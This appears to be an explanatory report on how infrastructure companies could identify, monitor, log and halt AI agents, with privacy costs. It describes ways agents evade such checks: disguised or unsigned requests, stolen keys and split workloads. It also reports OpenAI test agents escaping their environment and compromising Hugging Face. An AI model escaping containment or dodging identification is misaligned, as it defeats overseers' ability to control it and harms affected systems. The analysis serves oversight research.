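# Tracking AI agents through compute providers, content delivery networks and payment systems: what it helps to stop and what it costs in privacy

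## What infrastructure companies can see of an AI agent, and what a halt requires

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and services, with little human supervision. Most current agents combine a language model, which produces text, with an ordinary program that turns the text into actions. The program opens a web page, fills in a form, runs code or sends a payment, then passes the result back to the model, which produces the next instruction. An agent's operator is the person or company that runs it, and its user is the person or organisation whose instructions it follows. A software company may operate agents for many users, but someone who downloads a model and runs it alone is both operator and user.

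AI agents can do little without the companies that rent out computers, deliver websites and process payments. These companies, known as intermediaries, could identify agents, record what they do and cut them off. This interests people who worry about agents committing fraud, breaking into computers or escaping their operators' control. It also raises the question of how much the companies would learn about people who use agents for ordinary purposes.

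Outside companies can stop an AI agent's actions because the model doesn't carry them out itself, as the legal scholar Perez explains in *The Law of Stop* (2026). When a model is asked to send an email, it only outputs a request, and the program that holds the email account sends the message. A company can therefore stop the action by revoking the program's password or digital key, closing its account or cutting its connection, whatever the model writes.

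### From rented machine to payment

An agent first needs a computer to run on. Compute providers such as Amazon Web Services rent out machines in their data centres, usually by the hour or the second. Customers can start and discard these machines with a few commands, and they decide what runs on them.

The agent sends requests to websites from its machine. Many sites use a content delivery network (CDN), a company such as Cloudflare whose servers receive visitors' requests before the website does. The CDN answers each request from a stored copy, passes it on to the website or refuses it.

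If the agent buys something, the money moves over a payment rail, such as a card network, a bank transfer system or a stablecoin (a digital token whose issuer ties its value to a currency). In a card purchase, the shop sends the card details through the network to the company that issued the card, which approves or declines the charge.

Suppose a fraudster downloads a freely available model, rents several machines from two compute providers and runs a copy of the same agent on each. The copies order goods under false names from online shops behind a CDN. They pay with virtual cards (card numbers that an issuer creates on request, without a plastic card) and later claim refunds by falsely saying the parcels never arrived. No AI company hosts the model, so none can read the agent's instructions or switch it off. The table shows what the infrastructure companies would ordinarily know.

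| Company | Sees | Does not ordinarily see |
|---|---|---|
| Compute provider | The customer's account and billing details; which machines run and when; how much data they send and to which addresses | The pages visited, the orders, the card numbers; machines at the other provider |
| CDN | The network address behind each request; its timing; the page it asks for; what the agent types into forms, where the CDN decrypts traffic for the shop | Who rents the machine at that address; what happens at sites that use another CDN; later refund claims |
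| Shop | The order, the name and delivery address, the card number, the refund claim | Orders at other shops; who holds the card account; who rents the machine |
| Card issuer | The account behind the cards; the shop, time and amount of each charge; disputes that reach it | The list of goods; the web requests; whether software or a person placed the order |

No single row contains the whole fraud, but an investigator could use some entries to link the rows. The network address in the CDN's records leads to a compute provider, which knows its customer, and the card number in the shop's records leads to an issuer, which knows the account holder. Either name may be false. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, describe a similar split for agents that call a model hosted by an AI company. The affected service observes actions, accounts and network traffic, while the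 model's vendor observes model calls and the account that pays for them, and neither can link the two alone. They consider existing investigative methods sufficient for a single incident, but doubt that investigators can repeat such work, across several organisations each time, as fast as agents produce incidents.

### Content and metadata

The entries in the table are also a mix of content and metadata. Content is what someone said or did, such as the text of an instruction, the goods in a basket or the wording of a refund claim. Metadata describes the circumstances: who acted, when, for how much and with whom. A card issuer works almost entirely with metadata, while a CDN that decrypts traffic handles both. A compute provider has only metadata unless it looks inside the customer's machines.

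An operator can build this distinction into its own record-keeping. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system of the same name that a computing facility uses to offer AI agents for scientific work. The facility records every user's usage, including the model, the number of sessions, the duration of each tool call and the number of tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes). It keeps the text of prompts and responses, and the exact commands agents issue, only for users who have opted in, and they can withdraw in their settings. The collecting software removes this content for everyone else. The facility wants the text because it helps to explain why some agent actions fail, which the usage figures alone would not.

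Metadata might be enough to raise suspicion of the refund fraud if it showed dozens of new cards on one account, all used at the same few shops, followed by a run of disputes. Proving that the parcels arrived and that the claims were lies requires access to content.

### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Later work often uses the vocabulary introduced in *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). *Visibility into AI Agents* defines visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. It sorts the measures that could provide this information into agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. Kolt (2025) repeats this division in his proposals for regulation in *Governing AI Agents*.

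An agent identifier is data attached to an agent's output that shows an agent is involved and, in stronger forms, which one. It could be a watermark on an image, or a line in the header of a request to an API, the interface through which one program uses another. A designer must decide which outputs carry the identifier, who can read it, and whether it singles out one agent or only shows that some agent is involved. The identifier may also point to what Chan and colleagues call an agent card, with details such as the agent's tools, its goals, its test results and the people responsible for it. A regulator that receives complaints about a financial scam could use an identifier in the transactions to find the matching card, then ask the operator to investigate the agent or shut it down.

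Real-time monitoring means reviewing an agent's activity as it happens, mostly with software, so that someone can flag, filter or pause a harmful action. It does not require a stored record. A messaging service can delete an abusive message without keeping a copy, and when Chan and colleagues wrote, some cloud companies already offered business customers language models without logging if automated abuse checks stayed on, though Google's version still kept logs for 72 hours. Because the software has to decide immediately, monitoring works best against breaches of clear rules, such as a spending limit or a ban on a particular tool. Some problems are visible only across many agents. For example, a large number of agents moving money quickly at the same time could overload a service, even if each agent's activity looks normal. Chan and colleagues suggest pausing a flagged action until the user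 confirms it, as banks do with suspicious payments.

Activity logs are records of some of an agent's inputs, outputs or actions. Investigators can use them to work backwards from a harm that nobody recognised at the time. An operator's log can show how a tool changed the agent's overall behaviour, while the tool provider's log shows more clearly what happened at the tool. Chan and colleagues point out that logs may have to be kept after the agent itself is gone, because its effects can appear late and a user can start a new agent with the old one's memory. In that case, investigators would have to read the two agents' logs together.

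These were options for discussion in 2024, and parts of them have since entered practical guidance. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organisations, lists logging the full chain of execution as a foundational control, and notes that AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires it. The framework also lists persistent agent IDs as a foundational control, and these should be specific enough to distinguish otherwise identical copies of an agent.

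### Agents without a central operator

All these measures are easiest for a company that runs agents for others, which Chan and colleagues call a deployer. The agents' inputs and outputs already pass through its systems, so it can add identifiers, monitor the agents and keep logs without asking anyone. A user who runs a downloaded agent bypasses that company, so in the refund fraud only the fraudster could label the agent and log its activity.

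For this case, Chan and colleagues turn to the companies that the agent cannot avoid as easily. Businesses rent machines by default to run software, and a very large deployment uses enough computing power for the provider to notice. If the provider can also establish that the activity comes from agents, it could ask the customer to prove that certain visibility measures are in place. This argument fits someone who runs thousands of agents better than the fraudster, whose few machines look like any small customer's.

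Tool and service providers can control agents by setting conditions on access. A financial institution could turn away agents that lack an identifier from a trusted operator. In his summary of *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan gives the example of a bank that requires a digital signature unique to the agent. An agent could evade this check by using the ordinary website and behaving like a human customer. Chan and colleagues discuss tests that detect disguised agents, and proof of human identity for high-risk actions, but they expect capable agents to forge or steal identity documents. They also expect many users to prefer the official interfaces because these are more convenient. That is plausible for honest users but offers little reassurance about fraudsters.

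Chan and colleagues call for further study of these measures and of ways to reduce their harms, rather than immediate adoption, because compute providers could infer sensitive facts about customers and access rules could push users towards a few certified operators. In the meantime, they suggest experiments with voluntary standards, or identifier requirements limited to tools with dangerous uses, such as scientific platforms that handle pathogens.

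### The four steps of a halt

To halt a harmful agent, someone has to detect the harm, trace it to an agent and to the party responsible, reach every running copy, and act in time to prevent further harm. A failure at any step can leave the agent running.

Even with the available records, a rogue agent is hard to detect from outside. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 practitioners from security, intelligence and AI safety about how to spot AI systems outside human control. The interviews indicated that a rogue agent's use of computing power is hard to distinguish from legitimate automated traffic. The most reliable infrastructure signal the paper identifies is traffic to the few cloud companies that serve the most capable models. An agent that runs on its own copy of a model sends no such traffic, and the paper finds that outsiders see less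 as agents move from cloud services to self-hosted machines. In the refund fraud, the shops and the card issuer would probably give the first warning, once there were enough claims to show a pattern.

Attribution needs more than a trace of what the agent did. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) reviews 63 public artifacts on agents, including research papers, benchmarks and engineering notes, and finds monitoring or traces clearly present in 37. Monitoring and traces can establish that an agent called an API, but not who authorised the call.

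A victim can sometimes stop an attack without attributing it. In July 2026 OpenAI agents under test broke out of their closed environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez recounts that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents days later. Chocron and colleagues stress that Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the attack traffic and ask it to intervene. A defender in that position can protect its own systems, but the agents behind the attack may still be running. For such cases, Chocron and colleagues propose that an investigator plant distinctive material where the agent will encounter it, and that the model's vendor then search its logs for that material. This method doesn't work when the agent's operator runs the model independently,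 as the fraudster does.

Identifiers, monitoring and logs provide the information needed for detection and attribution. Reaching every copy of an agent and acting in time also require control over the machines, accounts or connections it uses. If one compute provider closes the fraudster's account, the copies at the other provider keep running, and the first provider's records may not show that they exist. Agents can also start other agents, and Chan and colleagues note that there is a lack of methods for determining when this has happened. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutdown as relatively straightforward for AI systems confined to data centres, provided that someone finds the right hardware, for instance through its network address. It says that tracking down many copies scattered across consumer computers or a botnet (a network of hijacked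 machines) could be effectively impossible.

A halt also has to happen quickly. Bollinger and colleagues contrast human attack campaigns, which unfold over weeks or months, with an agent that could acquire resources in hours. An investigator who opens a log a week later may identify the fraudster without having prevented any of the orders. Chan notes that information reduces risk only if someone has an effective process for acting on it, and Kolt observes that monitoring identifies problems without penalising or preventing them. Kolt adds that even a party with the technical means to switch off an agent may hesitate if doing so would cause large economic losses.

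Perez provides some evidence on which kind of power is missing. He had two language models independently code about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, kept 1,213 for analysis, and found no stop in roughly 80 percent of them. Where a stop had been possible, informational, economic and societal harms mostly lacked someone with the legal or institutional authority to order it, while agentic systems mostly lacked the technical capacity. Machine coding of press-worthy incidents gives a rough picture at best. The refund fraud belongs to both groups because it is an economic harm caused by an agent. Perez also surveyed forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping, and none sets out fully how the parties should coordinate a stop, what evidence they must preserve or when the system may resume. *The 2026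 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes the infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful agent behaviour as less mature. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), an earlier proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, had listed this as one of three functions for systems outside the agent, along with attributing actions and shaping how agents interact.

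## Agent identifiers and how they tie a request to a responsible party

In the refund fraud, an investigator who starts from the CDN's records has to go through a compute provider to reach the fraudster. An agent identifier could shorten this search by pointing to a responsible company in the request itself.

Large AI companies already send weak identifiers. Software that requests a web page normally includes a user-agent string, a line of text that describes the program. GPTBot, which collects possible training data for OpenAI, includes its name and version in this string. Anyone can copy the string, so companies also publish the network addresses their software uses, and sites can check a request against those addresses. Search Engine Journal's *Complete Crawler List For AI User-Agents (Nov 2026)* (2026) relies mainly on these two signals to recognise AI crawlers and agents. The address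 check fails when the software runs outside the company's network. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can send requests from a user's device, and the crawler list marks these requests as unverified.

### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare announced in May 2025, replaces the address check with a digital signature. In Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet*, the company presents it as a way for publishers to decide which bots to admit without guessing. It builds on RFC 9421, a general standard for signing web requests from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops the internet's core technical standards. The procedure has four steps:

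1. The operator creates a key pair, which consists of two mathematically related numbers. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to make signatures. Anyone who has the public key can check a signature but cannot make one.
2. The operator publishes the public key at a standard location on its own web domain, where others can fetch it.
3. Before each request, the agent's software selects the parts to sign, such as the domain of the site it is contacting. It adds the current time, an expiry time and an identifier for the key, then signs the resulting text with the private key. The request carries the signature and a list of the parts it covers.
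4. The receiving site, or the CDN in front of it, looks up the public key, assembles the same text from the request as it arrived, and checks the signature. The check fails if someone has altered a covered part or signed with a different key.

The expiry time limits how long an eavesdropper could reuse a copied request. If the signature covers the site's domain, the copy is also useless at any other site. A company relaying the request could change any part that the agent's software left unsigned, and the signature would still pass the check.

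### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the sender had access to the private key and that nobody changed the signed parts of the request in transit. It connects the request to a domain, but someone still has to establish who controls that domain. The refund fraudster could register a domain under a false name, publish a key there and sign every order correctly.

The company that signs a request may also have no direct dealings with the person instructing the agent. In August 2025, *The age of agents* (Lee) introduced Cloudflare's category of "signed agents" for agents that end users direct. The infrastructure that runs these agents signs their requests. Browserbase, for example, supplies remote browsers to AI applications. Its signature shows that a request came through Browserbase, but not necessarily which application or user sent it.

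Separate keys can show more precisely who is responsible for a request. Cloudflare's Browser Rendering lets software control a browser on Cloudflare's machines, and the company's URL Scanner uses that browser to examine web addresses. Lee explains that the scanner has a different signature from Browser Rendering and that only the scanner qualifies as a verified bot. A site can therefore admit the scanner without admitting everyone who uses Browser Rendering.

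A signature also isn't evidence of good conduct. In *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (October 2026), Cloudflare acknowledged this and announced continuous checks on the bots it had verified. The checks cover whether a bot follows robots.txt, a file that states where bots may go on a site, and whether it slows down when a site responds that it has sent too many requests. These checks are useful for judging how a crawler treats sites, but an agent could pass both while placing fraudulent orders.

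### Identifying a single agent and its authority

A key that thousands of agents share cannot show which of them made a request. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Chan and colleagues, proposes giving each instance of an AI system, such as one chat session, its own identifier. The identifier would link to information like that on an agent card, such as the instance's safety certifications. Instance identifiers could show the shops in the refund fraud whether ten suspicious orders came from one instance of the agent or from ten.

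A shop may also need proof that a user authorised the agent to act. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes providing this proof by extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, two widely used systems for managing access. OAuth lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. OpenID Connect also confirms who has logged in, and many websites use it to let visitors sign in with an account from another company. The proposal adds credentials and other data specific to agents, so users can restrict what an agent may do and others can later trace who authorised it.

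*AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation*, a conference version of the proposal, describes a framework in which the user issues a credential that includes the AI system's unique identity. The framework also turns permissions written in ordinary language into precise rules that software can enforce and auditors can examine. If a user allows an agent to spend £100 a week at two grocery shops, for example, a shop could check an order against those limits and keep the credential in case the user later denies authorising the purchase.

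Such limits are easy to write for buying groceries but harder for open-ended work. A user who cannot predict which tools an agent will need must either grant broad permissions in advance or answer repeated requests, which the user may start approving without reading. Limits are also harder to set when agents pass tasks to other agents, because each agent should receive only the authority its part of the task requires. Teams that share an agent may also have members with different access rights.

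Delegation credentials help most when an agent goes beyond an honest user's instructions or a user disputes an order. A refund fraudster would willingly authorise every purchase, so his credential would help an investigator only if someone had verified his identity.

### The four levels of Trusted Agent Delegation

In November 2026, Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity proposed Trusted Agent Delegation, a way to distinguish between an agent's users. Tools for Humanity is the company behind World ID, a credential meant to prove its holder is human. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) starts from the premise that agents act for millions of people, while the servers they contact detect only an intermediary. The proposal focuses on agents that an operator hosts remotely. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, names Meta's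 Muse and OpenAI's dots as Cloudflare's examples.

A website can block a VPN, a service that hides a visitor's network address, and ask the visitor to switch it off. Cloudflare argues that sites lose this option when most traffic comes from agents, though Rijo notes that its post gives neither a current figure nor a date for that change. In Cloudflare's published traffic data, bots made 60.6 percent of requests for web pages in the week to 10 August 2026. That category also includes search crawlers and scanners, according to Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access*, so the figure is only an upper limit on the share of agents.

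Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* recounts Cloudflare's example of Ezra, a personal assistant who runs errands for four clients. A shop cannot prove which client authorised a disputed purchase, because it dealt only with Ezra. A bank notices that one client is using her to guess passwords, but it can stop this only by banning Ezra, which also locks out the other three clients. The proposal defines four levels of user identification, and a site would choose a level according to the risk. The table applies these levels to the bank example.

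| Level | What the bank receives | Whom or what it can block | Who else is cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No identifier for the client | Ezra | The three other clients |
| Session | An identifier that connects the requests within one session | The current session | None of the other clients; the same client can start a new session |
| Account | A stable identifier from the operator or a third party | That client's account across sessions | None of the other clients; the same client may return through another assistant or account |
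| Unique | A third-party identifier that persists everywhere, such as a government ID or World ID | That client, even through another assistant | None of the other clients who have such an identifier; the bank also turns away anyone without one |

Identifying agents at the account level would solve much of the problem in this example. The bank could block the password guesser, and the shop could record which client's account ordered the disputed goods. A stable identifier would also let a site build trust in a regular customer whose agent otherwise looks like any other automated visitor.

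The proposal would also require operators to act when a site reports an abusive user, much as email providers act on spam reports. Cloudflare plans to require evidence of such controls before it grants verified status. Biometric Update also reports that in a survey of 2,026 US adults by SEON, a fraud prevention company, 65 percent said they would hold the company behind an agent responsible for fraud. Websites currently bear most of the cost.

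A reporting duty works only if the operator is honest. The refund fraudster operates his own agents, so any complaint would go to him. He could also start new sessions and issue new account identifiers whenever a shop blocked the old ones. To stop him, the shop would have to refuse his key or demand an identifier from a third party. At the unique level he could not invent another customer, but he might buy or borrow someone else's credential.

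Tiago Sada, chief product officer of Tools for Humanity, says that AI can defeat new identity signals quickly, sometimes within 12 months. His company sells a competing form of proof, so it has an interest in this assessment. Sada says World ID has more than 40 million users, nearly 20 million of them verified in person. A large international shop that accepted only World ID would still turn away most of its customers. Identifiers that persist across services also make it possible to tell that separate actions belong to the same person (linkability), unless anonymous credentials or similar techniques prevent it.

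The four levels are still a proposal. Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity are forming a working group and plan to take specific problems to the IETF, but have announced no timetable.

### Using an identifier to block an agent

An identifier can be used to stop an agent when someone can refuse requests that carry it. The operator can block requests most broadly by revoking a signing key, for instance by removing the public key from its website. Sites that then look up the key can no longer verify signatures made with it. Sites that have stored a copy may keep accepting those signatures until they update it, so revocation may not take effect immediately.

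A CDN can reach a similar result across its own network without the operator's cooperation. According to Cloudflare's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, the company removes verified status from bots that abuse its trust. Its newer directory, BotBase, also tracks bots and agents that behave badly. Biometric Update reports that Cloudflare advises most sites to allow verified bots and agents. An agent that loses verified status no longer benefits from that advice, though it is not automatically blocked everywhere.

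In November 2026, Cloudflare's *See the agents, set the terms* announced more visibility and control over personal agents for site owners. A site can allow, restrict or block a particular agent, across the whole site or on selected pages. It can also block one account by using a hashed user ID, a code computed from an account identifier that does not display the identifier itself. According to Biometric Update, Cloudflare's Account Abuse Protection, which is in early access, can show that a personal agent made a login or sign-up request. The site can then apply a firewall rule to the hashed user ID behind that request, and the agent's other users keep their access.

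A narrower block harms fewer bystanders but is easier to escape. If every copy of a harmful agent signs with the same key, a site can refuse all of them with one rule, without knowing how many there are. If each copy has its own identifier, the site can block only the harmful ones but has to find out which identifiers are theirs. An operator could support both kinds of block by using one key for its whole service and a separate identifier for each instance or user.

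All of these blocks leave the agent running, so it could move to another site or return without a signature. An operator that receives a report can shut down the agents it hosts, so an identifier that leads to a responsive operator is more useful than one that only supports a ban.

### Unsigned agents, stolen keys and agents on personal devices

Agents do not have to sign their requests. In August 2026, Cloudflare announced readable names that agents can choose to use on top of Web Bot Auth. A research agent could use a name such as research.example.cloudflare.pay to show a merchant which organisation it acts for. Search Engine Journal reports that operators can leave their agents undeclared, but merchants can require identification. Cloudflare treats an undeclared agent like a visitor using a VPN, who may be trustworthy but has more to prove. Sites are left to detect agents that neither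 sign their requests nor declare themselves.

Honest operators will sign their agents' requests if signing gives the agents better access. Bryan Becker, the Cloudflare product director who presented Trusted Agent Delegation, wants sites to give compliant agents more access because users may otherwise switch to agents that ignore the rules. The refund fraudster has less reason to sign as long as shops accept unsigned orders. If shops rejected unsigned orders, he would have to obtain a trusted identity, but the shops would also lose customers whose agents do not support signing.

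Someone can also steal an operator's private key and send requests that pass the same check as the operator's, so investigators may start with the wrong company. Revoking the key ends the impersonation, but it also interrupts the operator's own agents until they have a new key.

Keys are particularly hard to protect on a user's own device. 1Password, the password manager company, explains that a cloud platform can use special hardware to confirm which program is running. A typical consumer laptop offers no such guarantee, and other programs under the same user account can read keys from an agent's memory. If a software company put the same private key in every copy of its agent, any customer could try to extract it. Giving each device its own key would limit the damage from a theft, but sites would then have to decide whether to trust many unfamiliar keys, and each key could serve as a lasting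 identifier for one person's device.

### Adoption and the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity

The first signed agents in Cloudflare's programme were ChatGPT agent, Browserbase, Anchor Browser and Goose, an open-source agent from the payments company Block. By November 2026, Cloudflare's directory of known bots and agents had more than 800 entries and was receiving about 50 applications a week, according to Biometric Update. The total does not show how many sign their requests, because Cloudflare also accepts other methods of verification. Observer's *Matthew Prince Wants Cloudflare to Gatekeep the Agentic Web* (2026) reports that Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay are built on Web Bot Auth, which gives operators of shopping agents a commercial reason to adopt it.

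Approval may be harder for small operators. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* objects that Cloudflare requires a minimum volume of traffic for its list and removes inactive entries. A personal agent that visits a site twice a month fits these rules poorly, even if it signs every request. The criticism concerns Cloudflare's programme more than the signature method, which other companies can also use.

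RFC 9421 specifies how to sign web requests in general, but the IETF is still working on a standard for applying it to bots and agents. In November 2026 Cloudflare said it would continue to co-author and refine both Web Bot Auth and MOLE, an emerging protocol that would let sites limit the rate of requests without an identifier for each user.

No court has yet required AI agents to identify themselves. The closest case is *Amazon v. Perplexity*, which concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity with a built-in agent that can shop for its user. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* reports that Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the Amazon store. Perplexity chose not to send a user-agent string that would have revealed when the agent was active and allowed Amazon to block it. According to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned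 Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, Amazon also accuses Perplexity of disguising the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026 a district judge found "strong evidence" of a violation and temporarily barred Perplexity's agent from Amazon, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August. Amazon then asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. The lawsuit continues in the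 district court.

The main question in the appeal was who had accessed Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the user's machine, and its agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers do not contact Amazon directly. The court therefore concluded that the user was accessing Amazon with Perplexity's help, and that Amazon was unlikely to win its claim against Perplexity under the computer-access law. National Law Review reports no holding on whether an agent must identify itself, and stresses that the decision does not give agents general immunity.

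The reasoning may not extend to agents that run entirely on an operator's servers, because those servers do contact the website. It most helps companies whose agents work through a browser on the user's device, where signing keys are also hardest to protect. For now, a website owner in the Ninth Circuit who wants to block such an agent has weaker support from federal computer-access law and more reason to rely on technical controls.

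## Compute providers and their records of customers and workloads

A compute provider can shut down the rented machine an agent runs on, while a website can only turn the agent away. But someone first has to identify the machine, and providers ordinarily know little about what their customers' machines are doing.

### Four roles for a compute provider

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute providers could support AI regulation in four roles. Governments already require similar work of airlines, which must maintain security plans, keep passenger records, check identities and deny boarding to some people. As a securer, a compute provider protects the models and data on its machines from theft and sabotage. As a record keeper, it stores information about its customers and how much computing power they use, which can help investigators after an incident.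 As a verifier, it checks facts such as a customer's identity or the size of the model they are training. As an enforcer, it restricts or withdraws service from customers who break the rules.

Heim and colleagues consider record keeping and account closure highly feasible because providers already do both. They think providers currently cannot cut off a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. However, one of their examples of enforcement is disabling an AI system that spreads like a computer worm. A provider could close the account behind such a system, but without looking inside its customers' machines, it would probably need someone else to identify the account.

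### What a provider records and what it cannot read

Heim and colleagues used interviews and the privacy policies of large and small companies to compile a list of the information that providers collect. The table summarises their findings. A cluster is a group of linked machines that work on the same task.

| Type of record | Examples | Does the provider collect it? | Can the customer falsify it? |
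|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, card data, network addresses used to log in | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing data | Type and number of machines, hours of use | Yes | Hardly, if at all |
| Cluster measurements | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, by changing how the program runs, probably at some cost in speed |
| Machine measurements | How busy each chip is, how fast it reads from memory | Some providers do | Partly, in the same way |
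| Code and data | Programs, files, settings | No | The provider has no record to check |

Providers also measure how much data enters and leaves a cluster, and sometimes charge for it. In the refund fraud, the provider would have reliable records of how long each machine ran and how much data it sent, but the name on the account, which an investigator needs most, is much easier to fake.

Providers' knowledge of their customers' workloads is limited partly by their own rules. Providers control the software that divides a physical computer among several customers, and this software can often read a customer's memory and disks. But they promise not to access customer data without permission, except to keep the service working or to comply with the law. They also audit employees' access.

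With confidential computing, the processor encrypts the customer's data in memory while a program is using it, so the provider's own software cannot read it. Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, supports this, as do data centre processors from AMD and Intel. The provider still knows who pays for the machine and how long it runs. It can also measure the machine's power use and traffic, and turn the machine off.

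The same hardware can help a customer prove what it is running. The chip signs a statement about the program it has loaded, and the customer can pass it to the provider or a regulator without revealing any data. An honest operator might use this to show that its agents run on software that keeps logs. Heim and colleagues caution that nobody has fully validated such proofs in commercial use. Even a sound proof would cover only the program, and the refund fraudster could run ordinary software with dishonest instructions.

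### Telling training from use, and agents from other programs

A provider can try to infer what kind of job a customer is running without reading the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues call this workload classification. They focus mainly on distinguishing training, in which a model learns from a large set of data, from inference, in which the finished model answers requests.

Training a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) produces a distinctive workload pattern. When Heim and colleagues wrote, such a run used tens of thousands of specialised AI chips. The chips stay busy at a fairly constant rate and exchange data in regular patterns, and the cluster exchanges little data with the internet. A model that serves the public has to exchange data with its users, and its workload tends to rise and fall with demand.

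Software can learn to recognise such patterns. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that distinguished ten types of AI model with 95 percent accuracy after training on measurements from more than 3,000 jobs on a computing cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Other researchers classified jobs by their power use alone. In most of this research, the scientists ran the jobs themselves on few types of hardware, so customers' jobs would probably be harder to classify.

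A classifier with 95 percent accuracy could still flag far more ordinary jobs than large training runs. Suppose a provider checks 10,000 jobs, of which ten are large training runs, and the classifier is wrong about 5 percent of each kind. It would flag nine or ten of the training runs and about 500 other jobs. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest that providers first rule out every customer without enough chips to train a frontier model. The remaining customers would declare what they are doing, and the provider would compare the declarations with its measurements and investigate doubtful cases.

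None of these patterns separates an agent from other software. If an AI company hosts the model, the rented machine runs only the program that carries out the model's instructions. That program needs no AI chips and looks from outside like any small program that visits websites. If the fraudster runs a downloaded model on the rented machine, the machine's AI chips work in bursts as the model writes, but a customer service chatbot could produce the same bursts.

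Network traffic helps a little, since it could show that a machine contacts the same few shops all day, but a price comparison service does this too. The shops' records of orders and refund claims contain the evidence that distinguishes the two.

### Why size thresholds miss small deployments

Providers are better at measuring how much computing a customer does than at identifying its purpose. Heim and colleagues call this measurement compute accounting. The simplest version needs only billing data and an assumption about how hard the chips work:

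operations = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × seconds of use × share of peak speed achieved

An operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication. If the provider sets the last factor to one, the result is the most computing the customer could have done. Counters on the chips give a more precise figure.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, used a threshold for training compute, generally 10²⁶ operations, to decide which models developers had to report. To reach that threshold in 90 days, a developer would need tens of thousands of H100 chips. Few customers can rent that many, so a provider could check each of them closely without burdening its other customers.

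The refund fraudster would fall far below this threshold. An H100 chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision commonly used for AI. If he rented eight of them for 30 days to run a downloaded model, they could perform at most about 2 × 10²² operations, which is about one five-thousandth of the threshold. If he used a hosted model, he would not rent any AI chips.

Size is still a useful warning sign for very large deployments. Heim and colleagues point out that the computing power used for inference is related to how many copies of a model are running and how fast they work. They suggest that regulators could also base thresholds on a system's access to the internet or to physical equipment, and on its ability to act with little supervision. These criteria would suit small agent deployments much better, but they don't appear on a bill, so a provider would have to ask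 the customer about them.

Customers can also split their work to stay under a threshold. A developer could train a model for a month at each of three providers, so that none of them records the total. Heim and colleagues recommend measuring the rate of computing as well, because the developer would still need an unusually powerful cluster each month. Measuring the rate doesn't help against someone who needs only a few cheap machines from each provider.

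### Know-your-customer rules for compute

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a company to verify its customers' identities. In 2023 Egan and Heim proposed a KYC scheme for customers who rent large amounts of computing power, drawing on the rules for banks. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could adopt banks' most thorough checks, which may include commissioning a report on the people who ultimately own a company. A passport scan alone would not be enough, because a well-funded customer might hide behind several companies.

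The US Commerce Department proposed a broader rule in January 2024. The rule, archived in AGORA's collection of AI policy documents as *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), would require American compute providers to verify the identity of every foreign customer, however small. Providers would collect the customer's name, address, payment details, email address and telephone number, and the network addresses used to manage the account. They would keep these records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. Foreign resellers of American computing services would have to run similar checks.

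Under a separate part of the proposal, a provider would have to report any transaction with a foreign person that it knew could result in the training of a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber activity. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, knowledge included awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not avoid the requirement by ignoring warning signs. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* points out that the proposal also defined computing infrastructure broadly enough to include CDNs and proxy services.

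If the refund fraudster were a foreigner using an American provider, the identity checks would apply to him even if he rented a single machine. An American customer would be exempt once the provider had confirmed his nationality, so a foreign fraudster would have a reason to use a stolen American identity. Heim and colleagues, who prefer a scheme for frontier AI, cite criticism that checks on all foreign customers would do little against cyber threats and would harm privacy and the competitiveness of American providers.

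AGORA's entry, which uses a March 2025 copy of the rule, lists it as proposed and not enacted. The proposal was based on two executive orders, and President Trump revoked one of them, Biden's order on AI, in January 2025.

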